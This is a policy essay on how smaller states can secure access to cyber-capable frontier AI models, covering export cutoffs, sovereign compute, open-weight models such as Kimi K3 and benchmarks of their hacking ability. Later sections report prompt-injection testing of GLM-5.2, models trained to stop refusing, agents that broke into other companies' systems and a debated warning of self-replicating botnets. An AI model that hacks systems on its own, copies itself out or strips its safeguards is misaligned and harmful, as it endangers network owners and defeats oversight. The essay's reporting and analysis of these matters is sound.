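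Governments most need guaranteed access for software that nobody else will check. *Middle powers in the age of Anthropic's Mythos* (Stephens, 2026) reports that Mozilla used early access to Mythos to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox, which benefits everyone who updates the browser. A customs platform written for one government gets no such help. *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* (Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt) likewise argues that the US government needs the model for software its agencies own, because only the government is in a position to secure it. Devcore, a Taiwanese security company, told Stephens that it worries less about Windows or Android than about routers, printers and medical devices, whose makers have fewer resources for finding and patching flaws.

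The claim about sudden withdrawal has the best support. Woodward and Rogoyski wrote that access could be withdrawn within days, but in June Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply with the order. They expected some readers to dismiss the order as an aberration, and replied that governments tend to reuse a measure once they have shown that it works. The month after they published, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute before release because it wanted to make sure that US systems were secure first, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The administration had dropped the request by 11 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Britain is about as close an ally as the United States has, and its testers had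 been using American models for years. China could also withdraw access to its models, for instance after someone used one against Chinese interests.

It is less clear how much harm a cut-off does. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, written during the June shutdown, judged that Europe was not significantly worse off for the time being. Woodward and Rogoyski themselves call the exposure "prospective rather than immediate", because basic security failings still explain most successful intrusions. The businesses that suffered on 12 June had built the models into their daily work, and they had to stop mid-task. The harm grows with reliance, and a guarantee of access would encourage more reliance. Governments therefore have good reason to negotiate now, while they can still manage without the models, but a poor guarantee could leave them worse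 off than having no guarantee.

### Why producer states have the upper hand

Two political scientists, Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, described the underlying mechanism in 2019. Many global networks run through a few hubs. A state that controls a hub can cut an opponent off, which they call the chokepoint effect, or watch what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect. SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between the world's banks, shows both effects. Iran's banks could do little business abroad after SWIFT disconnected them in 2012, and the US Treasury has searched SWIFT's records since 2001 to trace terrorist money.

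Woodward and Rogoyski apply this argument to AI, where the hub is a handful of products and the cloud services that run them. The United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power used for frontier AI, and their companies made all fifty top-ranked models. In June the Commerce Department used the chokepoint to cut off access. The panopticon, the ability to monitor users through the hub, gets less attention, but an agreement on access would need rules on who else may read the usage records that a developer keeps.

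Some dependent states control hubs of their own. The Dutch company ASML leads the world in the lithography machines that print advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of those chips. Shih-Hao Chang, a researcher at Taiwan's Cybersecurity Research Center, told Stephens that semiconductors make Taiwan a partner important enough to deserve the best security tools. Australia has critical minerals. These assets are more useful for negotiating an agreement than for enforcing one. A government that stopped shipments of lithium or chip-making machines would hurt its own exporters and wait months for the effect, while Washington can switch off a model in an afternoon.

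American developers also earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, which gives them a motive to keep foreign customers connected. That motive didn't help in June, because Anthropic had to comply.

### What an agreement could contain

Woodward and Rogoyski want dependent states to seek standing assurances of access, like those governments already negotiate for energy and defence supplies. They list five terms: published criteria for restrictions, consultation beforehand, exemptions for allies, remedies and a right to buy a fallback. The events of June can help test what each term would achieve.

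Published criteria for reimposing controls would let an operator judge its risk before building on a foreign model. Lutnick's letter included none. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* later described similar uncertainty about the White House's "trusted partner" programme, which lets chosen companies use the most advanced models before release. The producer state would give up little by publishing criteria, since it would keep the power to act and only limit its reasons for doing so.

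Advance notice of a cutoff would be more useful but is harder to get. With two weeks' warning, a phone company could finish a scan, save the results and move the work to another model. But officials who believe that a bypass is exposing dangerous abilities will not leave the model running that long, because spies could use it during that time too. Notice makes sense for policy changes, but in an emergency the company would need an exemption instead.

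An exemption for allied infrastructure operators is therefore the most valuable term of an agreement, and it has to be ready before the next order. In June Anthropic couldn't tell quickly which users were foreign, let alone which of them ran power grids. Its new verification programme collects much of the information needed for a list of exempt operators. The exemption of 26 June showed that Commerce could write such a list, but the model went to US companies, as Albergotti and Smith (2026) reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. An agreement would add named foreign grid, telecom and port operators in advance.

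A proposal in War on the Rocks would give qualified American defenders verified and logged access to full-strength cyber tools, with emergency admission during a major incident. Emergency admission would also suit small countries, because some victims won't have been approved in advance. Costa Rica's finance ministry, for example, would have had little reason to hold a top-tier account until it was attacked in April 2022.

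An agreement could include a fallback right to keep the previous version of a model whenever a government suspends the latest one. Some Glasswing members happened to keep Mythos Preview in June while the newer models were off. A stronger fallback right would let a state run a licensed copy on computers within its borders. Developers would resist this because anyone who stole the weights would have the whole model. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt warn that limiting powerful models to a few defenders already makes those defenders attractive targets.

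The agreement should also cover future models. An agreement written in June that named only Mythos 5 would already be out of date. It should also set a maximum delay. The White House held models back from British testers on the grounds that US systems come first. That reason will apply to every new release, so a promise of simultaneous access is unlikely to last. A more modest promise, of access within, say, thirty days of the first American defenders getting it, would be easier to keep and to check.

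Remedies are the weakest item on the list. A refund is little use to a port that can't investigate an intrusion, and a small state has no court where it could make the US government restore a service.

A state that wants dependable access needs both a contract with the developer and a treaty with the developer's government. German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* recounts that the EU had negotiated ENISA's access with Anthropic alone, and the June order ended the deal, since a contract with a developer doesn't bind its government. A treaty with Washington wouldn't oblige Anthropic to accept a customer either, because the company can refuse or remove one at its discretion.

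### Putting defenders first

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, has a related proposal for how developers release models, which it calls differential access. Developers would promote weaker cyber tools and make them widely available, limit stronger ones to people they have checked, and give the most dangerous to very few. At every level, defenders would get earlier or fuller access than everyone else. In the strictest version, one trusted body would hold the model and run mock attacks for other organisations, so a waterworks could learn its weaknesses without using the model itself.

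Glasswing and OpenAI's trusted access scheme already follow part of this plan. A Lawfare article by the plan's proposers criticised both for lacking a concrete strategy to turn access into protection for the organisations that need it most. In the institute's memo to the US government, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt explain why access is not enough. Staff have to connect the model to their own systems and procedures, and many critical operators lack the money and expertise. Finding more flaws may not make an operator safer if it can't pause operations to patch them. Mythos also costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models, and the memo compares overusing models like it to shooting down cheap drones with missiles that cost millions.

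It proposes that the White House negotiate agreements with developers to give federal agencies, contractors and infrastructure operators access to current and future models, including cheap ones as well as the strongest. It also asks national laboratories to build tools that suggest other protections when an operator can't patch. These measures are for American defenders, so if Washington adopts them, foreign operators may wait longer for access unless their governments ask for the same terms. Woodward and Rogoyski would extend preferential access to allied cyber agencies, infrastructure operators and incident responders, and keep it in force when a government restricts general access.

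The memo's most useful lesson for a dependent state is to ask for more than access to the best model, because an agreement limited to that would leave out most of the country's operators. A few hundred accounts on the best model would help a national cyber agency, but a water company with two technicians would gain more from a cheaper model with tools and people to run it.

### Alignment or coordination

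Chatham House sets out two ways for a middle power, meaning a country with some international influence but no frontier developer, to improve its position. It can align with the United States or China, offering public data, energy or preferential treatment in return for advanced models and help building data centres. Or it can coordinate with other middle powers by sharing warnings, forming cross-border response teams and negotiating with AI companies as a bloc.

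Chatham House prefers coordination. It accepts that alignment brings benefits, but finds only a weak link between hosting AI infrastructure and defending a country's networks, and no guarantee of access to the newest models in a crisis. In the week before Lutnick withdrew the June order, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies of minerals and AI hardware, but they were still shut out of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026)).

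Middle powers that coordinate still have no frontier model to share, but they can pool warnings and responders. A bloc can also offer AI companies two things they want, the trust of many customers and a stable digital economy to sell into. This gives it more influence over Anthropic than over the Commerce Department. Even the EU, which negotiates for 27 countries, got access to Mythos about two months after the first American organisations and lost it immediately, but it could still use OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.

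The bluntest case for dealing directly with Washington comes from *After Mythos, Australia should prepare to battle for access to frontier AI*, an article in The Strategist, the journal of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a defence think tank. The article predicts that frontier models will become guarded national assets, which one government obtains from another. It notes that US officials refused Anthropic's first request to add partners. The United States sells Australia the F-35 fighter but kept the more secret F-22 for itself, and it could treat the best models like either aircraft. Safeguards will not remove another motive for withholding them. Every developed country has its own hackers, and a state that has found a way into foreign systems gains nothing by helping the owners close it.

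ASPI's article recommends that Australia use its American alliance to gain privileged access while investing in partnerships with Japan, South Korea, France, Britain and Canada. This combines Chatham House's two routes and is probably the best advice for a country in Australia's position. It is less useful to Ghana or Costa Rica, which have no comparable alliance. Their best chance is to join a group that negotiates for all its members. NATO offers something like this to its smaller members. OpenAI gave the alliance access to its most advanced cyber tools in November, and NATO staff built AI agents with OpenAI's help in an exercise (Tucker (2026), in *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI*). Regional organisations in Africa, Latin America and South-East Asia could try the same approach, though they would have less to offer in return.

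### What a promise is worth in a crisis

The main objection to guaranteed access is that a producer state will break its promise when keeping it becomes burdensome, which is when the customer needs it most. Satellite navigation is a precedent. The United States deliberately blurred the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. European allies that had depended on American protection for half a century still built their own system, Galileo. Russia revived GLONASS and China built BeiDou, and the combined cost ran to tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that when one state controls something the whole world needs, even its friends will duplicate it, because its assurances are never fully credible. They think the problem is worse with AI, because private companies own the models and owe their first duties to shareholders,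 creditors and their home government.

A wartime case followed within two months of their article. On 14 October 2026, Starshield, the military version of the Starlink satellite network, stopped working at full capacity in Ukraine. The disruption to the network, which Elon Musk's SpaceX operates and the Pentagon pays for, hampered communications within the Ukrainian army, according to PBS News' *How Starlink disruptions affected Ukraine's battlefield operations* (2026). Ukraine also reported trouble with the American data that warns it of ballistic missiles. Its European allies had nothing ready to replace either service (The Straits Times' *As Ukraine struggles with Starlink and US satellite data* (2026)). The loss of service came abruptly even though Ukraine was fighting the war with American help.

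A country can also make large investments and concessions to stay close to Washington without removing the risk. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024. It accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China, and got a framework for a vast data-centre campus. The chips there are American, as is much of the expertise. Yet the June order made no exception for Emiratis. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister, told Axios afterwards that trusted partners should be part of the process, "rather than having something that gets imposed".

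Defenders of negotiated access can answer that most interruptions aren't crises of that kind. The June order didn't respond to a war or an attack, and an agreed list of exempt operators could have spared foreign grids and phone companies without weakening the order's purpose. The British testers' problem ended in under three weeks. An agreement that prevents careless cut-offs is worth having, even if it can't prevent deliberate ones.

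A supplier that breaks its promise also risks losing customers. Experts expected the American space industry to suffer because of the disruption in Ukraine (Tucker, 2026, *The US space industry will suffer for Ukraine's Starlink outage, experts say*). By December, NATO allies wanted their own version of Starlink, and Canada had signed a satellite contract worth 2.3 billion Canadian dollars. This fits Farrell and Newman's theory, which predicts that a state that uses a chokepoint pushes its customers to build a way around it. But the threat of losing customers is a weak deterrent in the short run, because they have nowhere to go until the alternative exists. Galileo, Europe's alternative to GPS, didn't begin service until 2016.

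The most persuasive reply is that some of the benefit outlasts the access. An army needs its satellite link constantly, but a ministry that has a frontier model for a year can use it to find and fix flaws in its customs platform, and the fixes remain if Washington then ends the service. Guaranteed access is most valuable for this kind of work, and even an unreliable guarantee is worth using. Access is much less valuable to a port that uses the model to monitor its network every night, because that protection stops with the service unless the port has another model ready to take over.

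## The case for a capability of one's own

A port can rely on a second model only if no foreign government can switch that one off too. Woodward and Rogoyski report that after the June order the French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that European governments could not build on models that might vanish overnight. Many governments now want what they call sovereign AI, which the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, defines as a country's ability to design, develop and govern AI systems with its own infrastructure, data and people. Almost no country could do all of that, and analysts increasingly treat sovereignty as a matter of degree. A country can have more of it in some areas, such as chips, data centres or models, than in others.

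For cyber defence, a country mainly needs to be able to keep a capable model running when a foreign government objects. It could train a frontier model itself, or use domestic computers to run a model that someone else trained. Almost no government can afford to train one, but running one costs about as much as a large public IT project.

### Training a frontier model

Epoch AI, the research group whose figures Woodward and Rogoyski use, estimates that the hardware and energy cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown about 2.4 times a year since 2016, and about 3.5 times a year since 2020. At the faster rate, a budget that covers a run today would cover less than a fortieth of a run three years from now. Training a 2026 frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Projections for late 2027, which come partly from a consultancy, range from one to three billion dollars.

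The computers cost more than the training run. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run AI models, costs three to five billion dollars and draws 130 to 180 megawatts, compared with about five megawatts for Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer. A one-gigawatt data centre costs close to forty billion dollars, and its chips lose value quickly as better ones come out. A government would also have to hire researchers who know how to build such a model, and the leading companies already pay them very well.

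The cost of matching an existing model, however, falls quickly. Better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so in two years matching today's models would take an eighth of the computing, even on today's chips. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, a few million dollars in 2026 would train a model equal to one that cost tens of millions three years earlier. A determined government can therefore afford to match an older model, but its attackers will be using newer ones.

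Some governments train their own models anyway, because they fear being cut off from foreign ones. *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, counts about 40 per cent of national model projects as built from scratch. All of them are far behind the frontier. About two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, while Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion. Small models can still be useful. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Switzerland's Apertus to translate confidential documents, which it does better than one of Meta's models. But a country that wants a model to search its telecom core for flaws can download a much stronger one than it could train.

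### Running a model at home

Woodward and Rogoyski put prices on what a country without a frontier developer could realistically buy.

| What the country buys | What it involves | Rough cost in US dollars | Risk it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic inference | Computers at home that run open-weight or licensed models for government and critical infrastructure | Tens to low hundreds of millions | A foreign model is withdrawn |
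| Evaluation and staff | Independent tests of models, and people who can run and adapt them | Tens of millions a year | Nobody can judge or use the models |
| Fine-tuned models | Further training of open-weight models on national languages and specialist subjects | Under ten million per model | The market ignores local needs |
| Control of data | Legal authority over the data that models use, with power to audit them | Modest, mainly legal and administrative | Foreigners can see sensitive data |

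These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates. Moonshot's recommendation of at least 64 accelerators for running K3 allows a rough check on the first row. Woodward and Rogoyski's price for a large cluster works out at $30,000 to $50,000 per accelerator, including buildings and wiring. At that price, 64 accelerators would cost two to three million dollars. They would draw about 100 kilowatts.

A small public buyer would probably pay several times as much. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government projects, lists a section of a French supercomputer with 112 accelerators and a budget of €25 million. At that rate, 64 accelerators would cost about $15 million. By either estimate, a single installation costs less than the range in the table, and the difference would presumably cover serving more users, a second site and spare parts.

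The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests models, downloaded the weights of a Chinese model for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It ran them on its own cloud servers, without sending the developer any queries. It then repeated two of the developer's published tests to check that its set-up had not weakened the model. A dependent state could do the same, as long as the servers were in its own territory and no foreign company could shut them down.

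A water company with two technicians will never run such a machine, but a national cyber agency could run one for the country's operators, and small neighbouring countries could share one. Woodward and Rogoyski favour this kind of pooling. They also want the agency to regularly test switching from the rented model to the local one, since an untested fallback may not work when it is needed.

### Foreign parts in national programmes

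The sovereign AI index listed 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions when it came out in April 2026, according to Chavez's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (2026). By August it had 184 in 67 countries, including first projects in Ghana, Nepal and Paraguay. But ten governments account for about 90 per cent of the disclosed investment, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone account for nearly two-thirds. The investment totals include announced plans as well as money already spent, so they overstate what exists.

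Most of the projects depend on foreign companies. More than three-fifths of the infrastructure and model projects disclose a foreign partner, and about half disclose an American one. The American chip designer NVIDIA supplies 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects. Of the 25 model projects with a disclosed base model, 14 used Meta's Llama. The share of all infrastructure and model projects with no disclosed foreign partner has risen from 31 to 37 per cent since April.

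A national data centre gives a country more time to respond if the United States cuts off its access to AI, even though, as CNAS correctly concludes, the country still depends on American technology, just in a different part of the system. An online model can stop within 90 minutes of a letter from the Commerce Department. If the department bans chip sales instead, the accelerators already in the data centre keep working, and the country has a few years to find replacements. A phone company that depends on a model can keep using it during that time.

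A national data centre brings no such gain if it serves a closed American model. In June, customers who reached Anthropic's models through the big cloud platforms lost access when everyone else did, because the order bound the developer. A data centre also helps little if an American company operates it and has to obey a similar order. Many projects with "sovereign" in their name could fail in one of these two ways, and a government can check a project by asking who holds the model weights and who has administrator access.

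### What Kimi K3 could do in July

All this assumes the downloaded model is good enough to be worth running. The most careful public test of such a model is *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, published a week after Moonshot released K3.

The first test, ExploitBench, comes from Carnegie Mellon University and uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and builds the most powerful exploit it can. It earns credit for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program, through reading and writing memory it should not touch, to running code of its choice. An attacker who reaches the last stage can take over the target. The overall score is the percentage of available credits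 the model earns.

The second test is a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with a foothold inside and tries to complete a chain of 32 steps.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable US models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, overall score | 32% | 76% on average |
| Flaws exploited as far as running any code, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
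| Steps completed in the network, out of 32 | 17 on average | 28.5 on average |
| Complete attacks on the network, out of 10 attempts | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

*China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports the American average on ExploitBench. K3 did better than GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model until then, which scored 24 per cent and reached step 11. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

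The testers switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure the most the models could do, so an ordinary customer gets less from those models than the table suggests. K3's overall cyber rating came from ExploitBench alone, so its margin of error was wider than the other models'. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had built in a route to the goal. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone had given it access and told it to attack.

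K3 compares better with the models that most foreign defenders could use. In CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, Claude Opus 4.8, which stayed on sale throughout the June shutdown, scored 38 per cent on ExploitBench, and GPT-5.5 scored 41. Mythos Preview, which only chosen organisations could use, scored 57. The two reports are not perfectly comparable, since GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent in one and 24 in the other. But a defender who switched from Opus 4.8 to K3 would have lost only a little on this test, and would have had a model that the Commerce Department could not cut off with a letter.

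### How far behind the open models are

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, also from July, measures the lag in months. AISI takes an open-weight model, finds the closed model that performed about as well, and counts the time between their releases. On 70 short tasks, ranging from novice level to work for someone with ten years' experience, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the simulated network it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI trusts the short tasks more because it has many of them and few networks. Its overall estimate was four to seven months, compared with six to ten for models released in the first nine months of 2025.

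When the frontier moves quickly, an open model can be only a few months behind the best one and still score 32 per cent against its 76. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had recorded, so in the summer even a five-month-old model was much weaker than a new one. A government can use the lag to estimate how soon criminals will have today's best abilities, and the difference in scores to judge how badly outmatched its defenders would be today if they had only the open model and their attacker had the best one.

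Moonshot released the next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October and its weights in November. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Kimi had matched Mythos 5, the model at the centre of the June order, on three new simulated networks. No open-weight model had reached that level before. The new networks are also harder than the earlier ones. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes the first as a small company with real-time antivirus on every machine and its weaker login methods disabled. Kimi completed the whole attack on that network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*. Neither model completed the attack on the hardest network.

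With only ten attempts each, three successes against two is too small a difference to separate the models. Mythos 5 again ran without its safeguards, while Kimi K3 ran as Moonshot supplies it. Anthropic had released stronger models by then, and AISI thinks the lag in months has "broadly held". Breaking into a company network also takes different skills from writing a browser exploit, the task on which K3 had been weakest. Even so, about five months after Washington withdrew Mythos 5 worldwide, anyone with enough chips could download and run a model that did about as well in these tests.

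Moonshot had tried to make K3.1 Pro less dangerous. According to the company's account, summarised in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), its engineers noticed that the model got better at hacking as they trained it on general coding, so they removed security-related material from two stages of training for the public weights. On the company's own test of exploits for recent flaws, a version trained with the material solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks within three attempts, and the public version solved 81 per cent. The public version stayed behind the best closed models, as the company intended, but it kept most of the skills that an attacker or a defender would want.

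A government that distrusts both producer states might prefer Large 4, which the French company Mistral released with open weights in October. There seems to be no public test of its cyber skills, so a government that chose it could not know how much ability it was giving up.

### Jobs for a local model

Woodward and Rogoyski list work that doesn't need a frontier model, such as sorting logs and choosing patches, and that work would address most of what went wrong in the attacks on phone companies and power plants. Even a model from early 2026 should be able to read configuration files and flag the open private network and the factory password that let intruders into the smaller Polish heating plant. It should also be able to list routers whose management pages are reachable from the internet, or explain an unfamiliar alarm to a night-shift operator.

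The outcome is less certain for software that only one country uses. A customs platform that no outsider has reviewed probably has many flaws that a second-best model can find. Moonshot makes this argument for open weights, citing old code that rarely gets a security review. A frontier model would find more, including the combinations of small flaws that a patient attacker looks for. A ministry could sensibly run the local model all year and do a deeper search whenever it has access to a frontier model.

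Frontier models matter most for finding new flaws in software that experts have already examined closely, and for simulating an attack by a state that has them. A grid operator could use an open model to learn how it would fare against a skilled criminal gang, but the test might miss what the intelligence service of such a state could do.

Even where an open model is weaker, it can have practical advantages. The operator keeps its network maps and the records of its police interception system on its own premises. The developer can't change or retire the model, so an electricity company that has spent months checking its behaviour doesn't have to start again. The model also doesn't refuse requests. AISI found that K3.1 Pro refused none of its cyber tasks, while foreign operators who want to use Anthropic's model for a mock attack on a power grid need an approval that involves US officials.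 A foreign grid company can now run that exercise without outside approval, using an open model close to Mythos 5 in capability.

A country that runs its own agent would have to keep it well contained. Moonshot warns in its notes on K3 that the model may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when instructions are unclear. Such a decision could cut off service to a city if the agent were working on the live control system, but would only be a nuisance on a copy.

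Defenders also need a model that intruders can't turn against them. Attackers can hide instructions in the logs and emails that an agent reads. CAISI tried 31 publicly known versions of this attack on GLM-5.2, and none worked. An automated search for new versions eventually succeeded, though it took more attempts than against other open-weight models and fewer than against the closed American ones. Those tests don't rule out something hidden in the weights by whoever trained them, which is a reason to give a foreign model read-only access wherever that is enough.

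### The same weights in attackers' hands

The features that make an open model attractive to a customs ministry also make it useful to a gang that wants to extort the ministry. AISI points out that a developer of open weights can't monitor or ban users, and that anyone with the weights can often train the model not to refuse. K3.1 Pro had few refusals to remove. Each successful attack in AISI's tests cost about $42, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026).

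A country that declines to download K3.1 Pro does not keep it from the gangs, which already have it. Some opponents of open weights would say that a responsible government should not build its defence on models it wishes did not exist. Refusing would make sense only if it changed what Moonshot publishes next, and Ghana or Costa Rica has no such influence. Paying for a new open-weight model with strong hacking skills would be different, since that would add to what attackers can use.

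As the lag shrinks, both criminals and the national cyber agency get strong tools sooner. The agency starts with some advantages because it has the source code, the network plans and permission to log in. It loses those advantages if nobody installs the fixes or if it has no accelerators. A gang can rent 64 accelerators with a stolen credit card, while a ministry may need a year to buy them. Smaller models help a little with cost. At the developers' advertised prices, a long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over a dollar with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which didn't get as far.

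### Washington and the Chinese weights

Woodward and Rogoyski describe a dispute in the American AI industry, set off by reports in July that the United States might restrict Chinese open-weight models. The Little Tech Association wrote to the White House and the Commerce Department on behalf of 179 founders and companies, asking for safeguards based on a model's abilities, users and deployment, regardless of whether its weights are public. Two days later Microsoft, NVIDIA, Meta, Mistral, the Linux Foundation and others argued in a joint statement that defenders need models comparable to the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure that outsiders can't inspect. OpenAI and Anthropic did not sign the statement as first published, and were pressing officials to take the opposite position that week.

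All of these companies also had commercial interests at stake. Cheap open models take customers from OpenAI and Anthropic, while NVIDIA sells chips to anyone who wants to run such models. The claim about comparable models still deserves serious consideration, and the tests of K3.1 Pro have since strengthened it.

The association's letter distinguished between services that a Chinese company operates from abroad, which may deserve strict rules in critical systems, and weights that run on domestic computers with no connection to the developer. A US rule that ignored this difference could affect other countries. Washington could tell American cloud companies and download sites to drop the Chinese models, or sell chips only to buyers that agreed not to use them, just as it made limits on cooperation with China part of its deal with the Emirates. Governments that had bought American chips to run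 Chinese models would then be exposed to decisions made in both countries.

Beijing could also cut off the supply by telling its companies not to release the weights of their next generation of models. Neither government can erase a copy that a ministry already has on its disks. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise countries to store lawfully obtained weights and the means to run them, rather than rely on a download site. A ministry would need to check the licence first, because K3's weights came with restrictive terms, as *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reported in the summer.

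A stored model also becomes outdated. K3 was the best open model in July, but K3.1 Pro had overtaken it by November. If the supply of new weights stopped, the saved copy would still read logs as well as before, but it would fall further behind the attackers every few months.

The United States takes similar precautions. A June presidential memorandum directs US national-security agencies to use commercial or open-source models from several suppliers and to keep operational control of the systems they run on.

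### A test of defence

AISI and CAISI measured how well these models attack. A finance minister who has to find $50 million for computers needs to know how much harder a network is to break into when its owner has the model, and attack scores are only indirect evidence of that.

An evaluator could test whether an open-weight model is good enough to defend a given kind of network. The evaluator could build identical copies of a realistic system, such as a phone company's core with its routers and billing, and give them to teams of ordinary skill to secure over two weeks. Some teams would get conventional tools, some an open-weight model on 64 accelerators, and some the best closed model. The evaluator would then run the strongest available attacking agent against every copy, with someone watching the alarms, and count the break-ins. If the copies defended with the open model hold out about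 as well as those defended with the closed one, the open model is good enough for that kind of network. If they do no better than the copies defended with conventional tools, the government should spend the money on something else.

Telling a 20 per cent break-in rate from a 30 per cent one with reasonable confidence takes about 300 attacks per group, rather than ten, spread over several teams so that one very skilled engineer doesn't decide the result. The computing is affordable at tens of dollars per attack, and the engineers' time would be the main expense. The evaluator would have to repeat the tests as new models come out. AISI and CAISI have the simulated networks and access to closed models without safeguards. A dependent state could supply what they lack, such as the code of a real customs platform or the settings of a real grid.

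## The case for putting ordinary security first

A country with $50 million to spend on cyber defence might not need a frontier model. Many security officials think it would gain more if its operators spent the money on installing patches, replacing default passwords, requiring two-factor authentication and taking management pages off the internet. They consider access to frontier models secondary because most intruders still get in through weaknesses that engineers understood long before AI could exploit them.

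### Britain's cyber agency

Richard Horne, head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British operators and helps them after attacks, wrote that frontier AI would increasingly expose organisations that had not protected their systems, because flaws were becoming easier, faster and cheaper to find. Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC chief warns frontier AI will speed up cybersecurity threats* reports that he repeated the agency's existing advice to expose less to attack, install updates quickly and watch for intruders. He told Sky News that models such as Mythos were "not finding new attacks" but exposing more vulnerabilities, and that he did not yet consider AI a national security threat (Radio Royal). He still wanted organisations to act with ten times the urgency.

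In June 2026 Horne said that the NCSC had handled more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May, and believed that states were behind about 75 per cent of them. *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, from RUSI, the London defence think tank that hosted the lecture, quotes him as saying that far too many significant incidents were possible "because the fundamentals are not in place". The NCSC thinks it highly likely that attackers will be using AI by 2028 to exploit known weaknesses in ageing infrastructure technology, according to The Record's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure* (2026).

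The NCSC has also said, in an earlier assessment, that keeping pace with frontier AI is almost certainly critical to cyber resilience over the next decade. *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* (Witts, 2026) reports that Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, said in June that the British government was using the latest models to find flaws that would once have taken weeks or months to find. Britain can put basic security first more comfortably than Ghana can, because British experts usually have access to the models as well.

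### A faster version of an old contest

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, argues that AI has sped up attack and defence, but that defenders still have the same task of patching software flaws before attackers exploit them. It plays down the advantage of restricted models. Claude Opus 4.6, which was publicly available, scored 66.6 per cent on the CyberGym test, against 83.1 for the restricted Mythos Preview. Aisle, a startup that sells help with fixing flaws, gave eight cheap open-weight models the FreeBSD operating system code in which Mythos had found a flaw. All eight detected it, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens, but, as with the Amazon bypass, Aisle had shown the models where to look.

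R Street wants developers to sell frontier models on the open market, and does not conclude that access is secondary. In its example, a bank and an attacker have the same model, and the bank has the advantage because it can scan its own source code. That works for a bank that writes its own software, but a phone company rarely has the source code for its routers, and a water company is even less likely to get the code for its pump controllers. These operators do control how they configure their equipment, and many of the known weaknesses are in the configuration. For them, R Street's example supports ordinary security more than it supports buying the best model.

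### The September sceptics

Last summer several American developers disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents could build a network of hijacked computers (a botnet) capable of taking over the entire internet. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, replied that this "is not a credible warning". According to *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026), Amodei had not explained how the agents would break in, how the botnet would survive or how it would escape the police.

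Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne told Johnson that people were using cybersecurity as an excuse to argue about AI doom when businesses should have been hardening their systems. Matt Tait, who used to work for Britain's signals intelligence agency, saw no chance that Anthropic's best models could copy themselves to outside computers and run there, because they need hardware found almost only in data centres. Matt Hartman, a former official at the US agency CISA, said that developers could restrict what agents may do and watch for odd behaviour, though this would somewhat reduce speed and capability.

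These experts were mainly rejecting claims about AI acting on its own. A criminal gang doesn't need a model that escapes, since it can download an open-weight one and rent the chips to run it. The experts' scepticism is a good reason not to plan around the collapse of the internet, but it doesn't make an attack on a customs ministry less likely. Hartman's controls would still help the ministry, because limited permissions and good monitoring also hamper an intruder who has taken over an employee's account.

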